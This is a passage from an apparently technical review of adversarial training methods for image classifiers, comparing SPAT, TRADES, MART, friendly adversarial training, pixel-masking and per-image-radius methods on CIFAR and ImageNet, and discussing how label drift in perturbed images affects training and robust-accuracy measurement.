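| MART with SPAT, smoothing 0.3 | 81.93% | 61.87% | 59.59% | 51.57% |

| CIFAR-100 training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W |
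|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.77% | 34.42% | 31.51% | 30.10% |
| TRADES | 57.13% | 32.90% | 31.02% | 28.07% |
| TRADES with SPAT, smoothing 0.1 | 55.54% | 33.35% | 31.20% | 28.14% |
| MART | 58.56% | 36.46% | 34.12% | 30.16% |
| MART with SPAT, smoothing 0.2 | 60.28% | 36.91% | 34.66% | 30.93% |

Lee and colleagues concluded that SPAT consistently improves robust accuracy. It did so in all four pairs under PGD-20, but on CIFAR-10 three of the six robust scores rose and three fell. On CIFAR-100 all six rose, though the gains for TRADES under PGD-20 and C&W were below 0.2 points. SPAT lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points in three of the four pairs and raised it by 1.7 points for MART on CIFAR-100.

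On CIFAR-10, MART combined with SPAT has the highest accuracy under PGD-20 but the lowest under C&W, below even ordinary adversarial training. Adding SPAT to MART lowered accuracy under C&W by 1.71 points, which is more than any gain in robust accuracy in the two tables. C&W was the strongest of the three attacks for every network here, so SPAT made the CIFAR-10 MART model less robust to the hardest attack tested.

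Lee and colleagues attributed the mismatch to MART's training loss, which adds a term for the most probable wrong class. That may explain why MART without SPAT scores 5.2 points higher under PGD-20 than under C&W, but not why the gap grows to 8.0 points with SPAT, since both networks use the same training loss. A likelier reason is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become less useful to a particular attack without the network becoming much harder to fool. Gowal and colleagues found gradient masking in MART models. One such model, trained with additional images, scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

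Label smoothing in the training loss can produce a similar pattern. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that the robustness smoothing seems to provide is incomplete, and that attacks with larger steps and restarts can break it. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with smoothing of 0.4 gained 0.65 points under a 1,000-step cross-entropy attack but lost 0.11 points under the corresponding C&W attack. These results are a reason for caution about gains under PGD-20, but they are not direct evidence against SPAT, which does not smooth the training label.

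### A stronger attack for TRADES

The TRADES results are more solid, because accuracy rose under both PGD-20 and C&W. But they do not support the hypothesis. The original TRADES attack left the adversarially trained network with 71.58% accuracy, while the smoothed attack at 0.1 left it with 57.70%. Adding SPAT to TRADES therefore replaces a weak training attack with a stronger one. If a weaker attack preserves more of an image's class, as Lee and colleagues argued, the training images in the combined method should drift more than those in plain TRADES, and yet the classifier became more robust. (They compared the attacks on a network trained in the ordinary way, so the gap might be different on a TRADES network.)

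Gowal and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a control. They swapped the attacks used in ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, without smoothing the labels, and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with parts of AutoAttack and another strong attack. The last column shows results for training with 500,000 additional images.

| Training loss | Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, more images |
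|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Ordinary | KL, as in TRADES | 88.21% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| TRADES | KL, as in TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 52.76% | 58.98% |

Replacing the KL attack in TRADES with the ordinary cross-entropy attack raised robust accuracy by 0.85 points, about as much as the 0.90 points that SPAT added under PGD-20. The SPAT gain may therefore come entirely from dropping the KL attack rather than from smoothing. With more images, the same change lowered robust accuracy by 0.47 points, so it does not always help.

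In ordinary training, the weaker KL attack raised clean accuracy by 3.36 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.27 points. According to Lee and colleagues' measurements, this attack is about as strong as one with a smoothing of 0.4. The two attacks differ, but the result suggests that this much smoothing would reduce robustness at 8/255.

Lee and colleagues also tried SPAT with 500,000 originally unlabelled images that a classifier had labelled. They used a slightly smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, and a smoothing of 0.1. RST, an earlier method for training on such images, uses the TRADES loss.

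| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| RST | 89.65% | 63.00% |
| RST with SPAT | 89.52% | 63.47% |
| MART | 89.81% | 63.06% |
| MART with SPAT | 89.44% | 63.37% |

The gains of 0.47 and 0.31 points are too small to be strong evidence of an improvement. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same type of network ten times with additional images, robust accuracy varied by ±0.25 points. If that figure is a standard deviation, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. The runs without additional images varied by ±0.23 points, so the larger CIFAR-10 changes under PGD-20 and C&W are probably not due to chance, but most of the CIFAR-100 gains for TRADES could be.

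### Radius against smoothing

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a separate experiment with ordinary adversarial training. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 at three radii and with smoothing from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They tested every network with PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Training radius | Smoothing with the highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 |
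| 16/255 | 0.4 |

At each radius, robust accuracy fell when smoothing was above or below its best value. Clean accuracy kept rising as smoothing increased, until training failed at a smoothing value of 1.

Drift would produce this pattern. At 4/255 an attack can hardly change an image's class, so smoothing only makes training less demanding. At 16/255, where Lee and colleagues' images often looked ambiguous, there is more drift to prevent, so more smoothing is worthwhile. They suggested the method could help find a suitable radius.

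Attack strength alone would produce much the same order, because the test radius was always 8/255. A network trained at 4/255 faces stronger attacks in the test than in training, so it needs the strongest training attack possible at that radius. A network trained at 16/255 sees stronger attacks in training than in the test, so a weaker attack brings its training closer to the test. The best amount of smoothing would then rise with the training radius even if no image ever changed class.

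The result at 8/255 is harder to explain by matching the training and test radii. They are already equal there, which would favour no smoothing, yet smoothing of 0.2 did best. This supports drift, but other explanations remain. The test used cross-entropy PGD, which gave SPAT its most favourable results in the CIFAR-10 comparison and may also favour smoothing here. Robust overfitting could also matter, since weaker attacks on images the network already classifies well leave it less to memorise, and the paper does not state whether the scores come from the best checkpoint or the last one.

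Testing each network at its own training radius would help distinguish the two accounts. If smoothing helps only by matching training to the test, the best amount of smoothing should return to about 0 at 16/255, but if drift is the problem, some smoothing should still help. The test would need images that people still assign to the original class.

At a smoothing of 1, the labelled class has a target of 0, so the push on it is $+p_y$. The attack then always makes the image easier to classify, no matter how unsure the classifier is. Both the standard and the adversarially trained network were more accurate under this attack than on unaltered images. A network trained with this attack at 8/255 reached a clean accuracy of only 32.44% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

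Lee and colleagues presumed that training fails when the perturbed images are easier to classify than the original photographs. A plausible mechanism is that each perturbation reveals the label. The network can then learn to classify the perturbation instead of the photograph, much as the networks of Ilyas and colleagues learned from perturbations alone, which leaves it little basis for classifying test images without one. The collapse also shows that keeping the class intact is not enough. This setting should erase less of the original class than any other, but it gives the classifier no practice against adversarial changes. Lee and colleagues accepted this trade-off, so they looked for an intermediate value.

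### Missing controls and later tests

The hypothesis is about how people see the training images, but Lee and colleagues did not collect human labels of those images. They showed a few pictures and inferred the rest from how often the attacks succeeded. Without labels, we cannot tell whether SPAT reduced the share of ambiguous images at 8/255, or whether that share was large enough to matter.

They also gave no AutoAttack results, although Croce and Hein had published the test six months earlier. AutoAttack would have been especially informative for MART with SPAT because it does not rely on cross-entropy alone. The main tables give one figure per setting, with no repeated runs, and omit the simplest comparison, ordinary adversarial training with SPAT.

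The most important omission is a control matched for attack strength. This would compare a network trained with smoothed PGD to one trained with ordinary PGD at a smaller radius, chosen so that both attacks fool the current model equally often. If smoothed PGD still gave better robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the weakness of the smoothed attack alone could not explain the improvement. Human labels for a sample of adversarial images from each training run would then show whether the better network had also seen fewer ambiguous images.

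No one appears to have independently replicated SPAT. A 2021 master's thesis of the same title at Seoul National University continues the work of Lee and colleagues and claims further gains on STL-10, another set of photographs. The idea has not replaced the usual attack, and the survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) still describes cross-entropy as a common choice for it.

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tested the same hypothesis by another method. They first compute an ordinary perturbation $\delta$. A second network then produces a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the classifier trains on

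$$x' = x + M \odot \delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The mask network learns to keep the classifier's prediction close to the one for the full perturbation, and also to keep the loss on the inherited label low. A weight $\beta_1$ sets the importance of the second aim. Ideally, the mask would remove only changes that alter the human label. In practice the classifier's own loss stands in for human judgement, so the mask again preserves the class by making the attack less successful.

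The table gives results for a smaller network, PreAct ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The figures for the masked attacks are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.5 points.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 52.9% | 50.9% |
| Masked PGD, $\beta_1 = 0.05$ | 84.1% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Masked C&W, $\beta_1 = 0.05$ | 84.2% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
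| Masked PGD, $\beta_1 = 0.3$ | 88.0% | 51.1% | 47.8% |

With the small weight, both versions gained clean accuracy and more than two points under PGD-20, but almost nothing under C&W. With the large weight, masked PGD gained five points of clean accuracy and lost robustness under both attacks. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with SPAT. Their training loss also differs from the ordinary one, so the mask may not account for all of the improvement.

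## Other ways to limit drift during training

SPAT weakens the training attack by smoothing the label that guides it. Other methods stop the attack early, shield some pixels, give each image its own perturbation radius, or change the training target. Their designers mostly wanted to recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, and they saw altered images with doubtful labels as one cause of the loss. People can't judge every altered image during training, so each method needs an automatic sign that an image's class may have changed.

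### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training ends the attack on an image soon after the classifier misclassifies it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* to solve what they called the cross-over mixture problem. In their two-class illustration, the later steps of PGD moved altered images far past the decision boundary, among ordinary images of the other class. A classifier then has to give neighbouring points different labels and becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

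Ordinary PGD looks for the image with the highest loss in the ball. The friendly version looks for the lowest loss among images that the classifier gets wrong by a margin $\rho$:

$$\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_k L(\theta, x', k) \ge \rho$$

With cross-entropy, the left side of the condition equals $\log(\max_k p_k / p_y)$. A margin of 0.69 therefore requires the most probable class to be twice as probable as the labelled one.

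The algorithm runs PGD as usual but takes at most $\tau$ more steps after the first misclassification. If the classifier never misclassifies the example, the attack runs for its full number of steps. In the earlier example with three classes, "dog" overtook "horse" after one step. With $\tau = 0$ the attack would stop there, at a loss of 0.80 instead of the 2.30 it reached after two steps.

As the classifier becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the training attack automatically grows stronger. SPAT instead tends to weaken the attack late in training. In five repeated trials, clean accuracy kept falling as $\tau$ increased, while robust accuracy levelled off at about $\tau = 2$.

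To show the mixing, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer. The classes stayed apart for ordinary images, overlapped heavily after 20 steps of PGD, and overlapped much less with early stopping. This overlap can occur without semantic drift, since an attack on a standard network can move a frog's internal values in among those of horses while people still see a frog. Early stopping also doesn't help when an image has become ambiguous to people but the classifier still gives it the inherited label.

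The 2020 results on CIFAR-10 were among the best of their time. The scores for ordinary training and plain TRADES come from earlier papers.

| Network | Training | Radius | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-32-10 | Ordinary | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| | Friendly | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| | Friendly | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
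| | Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| | Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

Standard networks are still more accurate on ordinary images than the networks Zhang and colleagues trained. Their conclusion that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy is too strong, because it rests on a comparison with other adversarially trained networks.

Addepalli and colleagues later tested the method on ResNet-18 with AutoAttack at 8/255 and with GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack, at 16/255.

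| Training | Training radius | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% |
| Ordinary | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% |

At the usual radius, early stopping raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered robustness by less than half a point. At 16/255, it raised clean accuracy by more than ten points but lowered accuracy against attacks of that size by 3.8 points. Drift could explain part of this loss, since some images altered at 16/255 no longer fit their labels, but a weaker training attack would also cause such a loss.

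### Shielding the object or sparing the background

An attack can make an object hard to recognise only by changing the object or its surroundings, so a method could limit drift by restricting where the attack acts. Redgrave and Czajka shield the pixels that matter most to the class. Their method, salient information preserving adversarial training (SIP-AT), uses a map $M$ that is 1 for important colour values and 0 elsewhere. The classifier trains on

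$$x' = x + (1 - M) \odot \delta$$

where $\delta$ is an ordinary PGD perturbation. At test time, the attack may change every pixel. Redgrave and Czajka wanted the classifier to keep using fragile but informative details of the object, which ordinary adversarial training teaches it to ignore.

For CIFAR-10, they computed the maps from the gradient of an adversarially trained network. Each map contains the fewest colour values that together account for at least half of the gradient's total magnitude. For CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs, they also used hand-drawn outlines of the birds.

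Shielding the object's pixels from the attack limits drift but does not rule it out. An ordinary attack at 8/255 could erase the grey bird in the earlier example. If the attack cannot change the bird's pixels, it can still halve the contrast by brightening the sky, but the bird remains visible. It can also add traces of another class to the background.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did the opposite in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Their method, PART, keeps the full radius of 8/255 on important regions and lowers it to 7/255 everywhere else. It finds the important regions with Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer by their influence on a class score. PART is meant to make the classifier rely mainly on the object, but it leaves the object as exposed to drift as before.

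The idea came from an experiment that divided each image into quarters and attacked three at 12/255 and one at 6/255. Moving the weaker attack from the bottom right to the top left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00%, and accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.75% to 47.69%. The total budget was the same, so where the perturbation falls seems to matter, but the comparison involved only two networks.

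The main results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are averages of three runs.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean, with PART | AutoAttack, with PART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.58% | 41.63% | 83.42% | 41.74% |
| TRADES | 78.16% | 45.05% | 79.36% | 45.97% |
| MART | 76.82% | 45.10% | 78.67% | 45.19% |

On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, PART's small change to training consistently raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 points and robust accuracy by less than one point.

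Redgrave and Czajka compared both masks with ordinary adversarial training, using AutoAttack and five runs per method. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results.

| Network | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 74.39% | 68.33% | 28.40% |
| | PART | 79.99% | 75.34% | 34.89% |
| | SIP-AT | 82.34% | 77.69% | 35.10% |
| WideResNet-34 | Ordinary | 83.85% | 80.07% | 45.52% |
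| | PART | 78.48% | 73.88% | 33.84% |
| | SIP-AT | 86.07% | 81.26% | 36.50% |

Both masks helped the smaller network. On the larger one, ordinary training had robust accuracy at 8/255 about nine points higher than SIP-AT and almost twelve points higher than PART. On CIFAR-100, SIP-AT raised clean accuracy by 5.0 and 6.5 points on the two networks but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 3.0 and 4.2 points. PART lowered both scores on both networks.

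The baselines differ far more than the methods do. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, ordinary adversarial training scored 28.40% in this study, 41.63% in the PART paper and 48.58% in the tests by Addepalli and colleagues. An improvement over the lowest baseline may only make up for poor training settings.

Both masks could work for the reasons their designers gave: perturbing the object fully could teach a classifier to recognise it by robust features, and leaving the object untouched could let the classifier keep fragile ones. A simpler explanation is that both masks weaken the training attack, which tends to raise clean accuracy whichever part of the image is perturbed less. In the PART paper, lowering the outer radius further, from 7/255 towards 4/255, raised clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness. SIP-AT shows a larger trade-off of the same kind on CIFAR-100.

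Neither study tested randomly placed masks of the same size, a control that would settle this. Comparing each method with ordinary training at a slightly smaller radius would also help. Without such controls, the success of opposite masks is better evidence that weakening the attack helps than that shielding any particular part of the image does.

### Oracle-aligned training at large radii

Addepalli and colleagues blamed the 16-point loss of clean accuracy in ordinary training at 16/255 on images that no longer fit their labels. Their remedy, oracle-aligned adversarial training, divides the ball around an image into two sets:

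$$OI(x) = \{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : h(x') = h(x)\}, \qquad OS(x) = \{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : h(x') \ne h(x)\}$$

The first set preserves the human label and the second changes it. Ideally, the classifier would keep its answer on the first set, match people's answers on the second, and be free to give any answer on images that people cannot classify. Having people label images during training is impractical, so the method uses one attack designed to preserve the class and another designed to change it.

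The label-preserving attack maximises

$$L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda \, \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x')$$

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how differently a network responds to two images, and it agrees fairly well with people's judgements of similarity. An LPIPS penalty therefore discourages changes that people would find conspicuous. LPIPS usually relies on AlexNet, an older standard network. That version could not distinguish attacks on a robust model from attacks on a standard one, but a version based on an adversarially trained network could. Addepalli and colleagues treated attacks on the robust model as label-changing and attacks on the standard model as label-preserving, so they tested whether LPIPS could identify the source of each perturbation, not whether it matched what people saw.

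They also proved that some value of $\lambda$ always yields a label-preserving image. This is a weak guarantee, because a large enough penalty can make the best "attack" leave the image unchanged. They chose $\lambda = 1$ after looking at examples.

The label-changing attack is ordinary PGD at a large reference radius, which produces an image $\hat{x}$. The method then shrinks the perturbation to fit the current radius and trains the classifier to match a mixed target:

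$$\alpha \, p(x) + (1 - \alpha) \, p(\hat{x})$$

Here $p(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for the original image, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.8 during the last quarter of training. Suppose the classifier gives an original image of a frog probabilities of 0.80 for "frog" and 0.10 for "deer", and gives the strongly altered version 0.10 for "frog" and 0.80 for "deer". With $\alpha = 0.8$, the target is 0.66 for "frog" and 0.24 for "deer".

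The mixed target softens the label but almost never changes the most probable class. "Deer" can become the most probable class only if "frog" leads by less than 25 points on the original image, however convincing a deer the attack produces. Relabelling by self-distillation also softens targets, but the mixed target takes its second prediction from a more strongly altered image, so it can reflect the class that the attack is adding.

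The perturbation radius stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then rises steadily to 16/255. The two special attacks start only when the radius reaches 12/255, because Addepalli and colleagues regarded smaller perturbations as imperceptible. The method therefore does not address the ambiguous images that Bartoldson and colleagues later found at 8/255.

It builds on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which adds harmful changes to the network's parameters as well as to the images. The last column of the table shows results under two gradient-free attacks, which the researchers believe do not change an image's true class even at 16/255.

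| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% |
| | Oracle-aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| | Oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |

Clean accuracy stayed about the same and robustness improved at both radii. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, since the scores had standard deviations below 0.2 points over three runs of the ResNet-18 version. On CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 gained 3.0 points in clean accuracy and 0.8 points in accuracy under AutoAttack.

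Addepalli and colleagues removed parts of the method from the ResNet-18 version to find out which ones matter. Square is a gradient-free attack.

| Version | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 31.16% |
| No LPIPS penalty | 78.47% | 50.60% | 31.37% |
| No mixed target | 79.29% | 50.60% | 31.23% |
| Neither | 77.16% | 50.49% | 32.01% |
| Neither, and a constant radius of 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 31.75% |

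The complete method's clean accuracy is 8.6 points higher than that of the version in the last row. The growing radius accounts for 5.5 of those points, and the two parts aimed at drift add the other 3.1. Those two parts also add 0.9 points of robustness at 8/255. Doubling the image perturbations when the method alters the network's parameters, a detail unrelated to drift, adds the same amount of robustness.

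Training with the penalty and the mixed target improved clean accuracy but not robustness to Square at 16/255. This is consistent with label-changing images having taught the classifier to ignore real class content, since removing them should mainly help clean accuracy. But the penalty also weakens the training attack, which could produce the same results, so the table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

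Addepalli and colleagues judged by eye that low-contrast photographs changed class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones. Their method outperformed AWP by a wider margin on high-contrast test images, where attacks at 16/255 are more likely to leave the class unchanged.

### A separate radius for each image

If contrast and other properties make some images easier to change than others, a single radius will be too large for some and needlessly small for others. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, illustrated this with two CIFAR-10 photographs. The ball of radius 8/255 around a bird contained pictures that looked like deer, while a clear photograph of a deer still looked like a deer well beyond that radius. In effect, they wanted to train on each image at a radius just below its $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the size of the smallest perturbation that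 changes its class.

Since nobody can compute $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the algorithm uses the classifier's errors to set each image's radius. After ten epochs of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it attacks each image at slightly more than its current radius. If the classifier still gives the inherited label, the radius grows. If the classifier is right only at the current radius, the radius stays the same, and otherwise it shrinks. The algorithm averages each new value with the old one to avoid sudden jumps. If the classifier gets an image wrong even without an attack, the algorithm trains on the unaltered image.

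The table shows accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean, one radius | PGD, one radius | Clean, adaptive | PGD, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 42.36% | 87.26% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% | 44.84% | 91.34% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 19.91% | 63.90% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% | 25.49% | 68.80% | 24.36% |

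Clean accuracy rose by four to nine points, although a standard WideResNet-32-10 still did better on CIFAR-10, at 95.50%. Smaller average radii could explain part of the gain, but Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and the adaptive networks combined clean and robust accuracy better than any of them. The adaptive WideResNet's robustness is less certain than it appears in the table, because its accuracy fell from 62.77% to 58.20% against perturbations made on a separately trained copy.

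On ImageNet, adaptive training helped at the smaller of two test radii but hurt at the larger. A ResNet-50 trained at 16/255 for every image scored 49.11% at a test radius of 8/255 and 35.82% at 16/255. The adaptive version scored 54.63% and 22.72%. Training every image at a smaller radius would probably also raise the first score and lower the second.

Balaji and colleagues looked at images with very small and very large radii. Many with small radii seemed ambiguous and changed class at 16/255, whereas those with large radii stayed recognisable. This is encouraging, but the rule shrinks the radius both when a bird has turned into a deer and when the classifier gets a clear bird wrong because of noise. Adversarial training needs examples of the second kind.

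MMA, a related method by Ding and colleagues, sets each image's radius to the size of the shortest perturbation that fools the classifier. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), classifiers trained with MMA were no more robust than ordinary adversarially trained ones under AutoAttack, which did not exist in 2019. The 2024 paper replaces the search for a radius with fixed formulas that allow larger perturbations for images the classifier already handles well.

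The radius can also come from the data instead of the classifier. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that a classifier should be as robust at each point as the true classes allow. An earlier version, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), illustrates the idea with two pairs of points from opposite classes, one pair 0.2 apart and the other 1.1 apart. A single radius safe for both can be at most 0.1, which leaves most of the wider gap unprotected. In an extreme case that Chowdhury and Urner constructed, a radius only slightly too large makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

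Chowdhury and Urner proposed surrounding each example with a ball whose radius is $c$ times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If $c \le 1/2$, balls with different labels cannot overlap, because the radii of two such examples add up to at most the distance between them. They proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points drawn from these balls still approaches perfect accuracy as the dataset grows, provided that every input has only one possible label. For images with 3,072 colour values, however, their bound requires more than $10^{1400}$ examples.

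The rule would not stop drift in photographs either. With $c = 1/2$, the distances that Yang and colleagues measured in CIFAR-10 would give every training image a radius of at least 27/255, and the average radius would be 61/255. Attacks start to change classes at much smaller radii. Lowering the average to 8/255 would require a $c$ of about 0.065, and there is no theoretical reason to choose that value. Chowdhury and Urner tested the rule only on synthetic data.

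### Pulling the boundary back

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training can also push the decision boundary further from the training images than the radius requires along certain adversarial directions, which lowers clean accuracy. Their method narrows the margin by adding deliberately mislabelled examples to the training set.

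The earlier line with cats below 1 and dogs above 1 shows how this could work. With a training cat at 0.8, a training dog at 1.4 and a radius of 0.15, any boundary between 0.95 and 1.25 fits the training data. A boundary at 1.2 would misclassify every dog between 1 and 1.2. Suppose we also double the cat's perturbation, which moves it to 1.1, and label the result "dog" because that is what people see there, even though the original photograph shows a cat. The boundary must then be below 1.1 to fit this extra example.

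The project's code page, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, lists 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training reached 81.12% and 48.58% in tests by Addepalli and colleagues, though the training settings differed.

Researchers still disagree about how to treat images close to the decision boundary. Some methods give them extra weight, on the grounds that they determine where the boundary lies, while others weaken their perturbations. In tests by Wang and colleagues, weakening these perturbations hardly affected robustness, so the team used a fixed, reduced perturbation for such images. Weakening the attack on all the other images made the classifier clearly less robust. A method that weakens every attack, as both pixel masks do, therefore removes some useful training along with any harmful drift.

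### Automatic signs and human judgement

Hardly any of these studies asked people what the altered images showed.

| Method | What it changes | Sign that the class is at risk | Human check of altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly adversarial training | Number of attack steps | A wrong answer from the classifier | None reported |
| PART | Radius outside important regions | None; an activation map locates important regions | None reported |
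| SIP-AT | Pixels open to attack | Gradient map or human outline of the object | 330 people judged whether images had been altered, not their class |
| Oracle-aligned training | Attack and target | LPIPS and the classifier's predictions | Inspection by the researchers |
| Instance adaptive training | Radius of each image | A successful attack | Inspection by the researchers |
| Chowdhury and Urner's rule | Radius of each example | Distance to the nearest other class | None; synthetic data only |

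The bird outlines in SIP-AT are the only human judgements made for use in training, and they mark where the bird is, not whether an attack has changed it. Their benefit is unclear. A ResNet-50 trained with the outlines reached 52.28% clean accuracy and 5.04% robust accuracy at 8/255. Training with automatic maps gave 57.21% and 1.64%. Friendly adversarial training, which uses no map, scored higher than training with the outlines on both measures, with 53.19% and 5.60%.

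A classifier's error on an attacked image is weak evidence that the attack changed the image's class. Bartoldson and colleagues found that 72% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled the model still counted as valid. This share should be even higher early in training, when attacks add mostly noise. Friendly adversarial training stops its attacks soonest during this period.

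## Measuring the effect on robustness

Robust accuracy relies on inherited labels, so drift affects testing as well as training. If a new training method raises the score, the classifier may have improved, or the attack may have produced fewer test images with wrong labels. To tell which happened, researchers need a definition of error that does not depend on the inherited label.

### Two definitions of a robust error

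Subtracting the usual robust accuracy from 1 gives the share of $n$ test images on which some image in the ball makes the classifier $f$ abandon the inherited label:

$$E_{\text{inherited}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ \text{some } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i) \text{ has } f(x') \ne y_i \right]$$

The alternative compares the classifier with people:

$$E_{\text{human}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ \text{some } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i) \text{ has } h(x') \ne \bot \text{ and } f(x') \ne h(x') \right]$$

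The condition $h(x') \ne \bot$ excludes images that people cannot assign to any class. The two definitions agree if people see the inherited class everywhere in the ball. Where people see a different class, the first definition penalises a classifier for predicting that class, while the second penalises it for predicting the inherited one.

Suppose a test has 100 images. For 90 of them, people assign the same class to every picture in the perturbation ball. Each of the other 10 balls contains some pictures that people assign to a different class. Model A never changes its answer within those 10 balls, while Model B changes its answer in all 10 and agrees with people on every picture in six of them.

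| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right throughout the ball, 90 stable images | 70 | 74 |
| Keeps the inherited label throughout, other 10 images | 10 | 0 |
| Agrees with people throughout, other 10 images | 0 | 6 |
| Robust accuracy, inherited labels | 80% | 74% |
| Robust accuracy, human labels | 70% | 80% |

Model A leads by six points under the first definition and trails by ten under the second. A classifier that agreed with people on every example would score 90% under the first definition and 100% under the second.

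Nobody can compute the second score for real photographs, because people would have to judge images throughout the ball. Having people relabel the images that AutoAttack produces could correct some of Model B's false failures, but it would not reveal Model A's invariance errors, because AutoAttack finds no successful attack on Model A's 10 images.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to define adversarial examples for attacks without a pixel limit. The most common human label must be the same for the altered image as for the original, and the classifier must give a different answer. A horse altered into a convincing dog fails the first condition, so it does not count against a classifier that answers "dog". This removes false failures, but the definition also leaves out invariance errors, such as a classifier still answering "horse" for that image.

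### Keeping or removing drifted test images

Lee and colleagues, who designed SPAT, would exclude ambiguous images from training but accept them in tests, where an evaluator can still use the dominant class. Bartoldson and colleagues would remove invalid images from tests too, so that scores measure how close a model comes to human performance. They would also prefer attacks that produce only valid images.

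The two positions overlap more than they seem to. The validity rule in the CIFAR-10 count keeps an image if two of four raters choose the inherited label, so most images in which that class is still dominant would stay in the test. The positions disagree about the rest. The argument for keeping ambiguous images does not apply to deceptive ones, because their dominant class is the answer the test marks as wrong. If an image has no dominant class, no answer is right, and counting it as an error makes perfect robustness impossible.

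Keeping every image is practical because all models are tested the same way and nobody has to judge the images. Rankings wouldn't change if invalid images lowered every model's score by about the same amount. That seems unlikely, because attacks on more robust models tend to add more visible class content. Drift may therefore lower the best models' scores the most.

Removal causes its own bias if each model's attack decides which images to drop. With $C$ correct answers and $I$ invalid images among the failures, the new score is

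$$\frac{C}{n - I}$$

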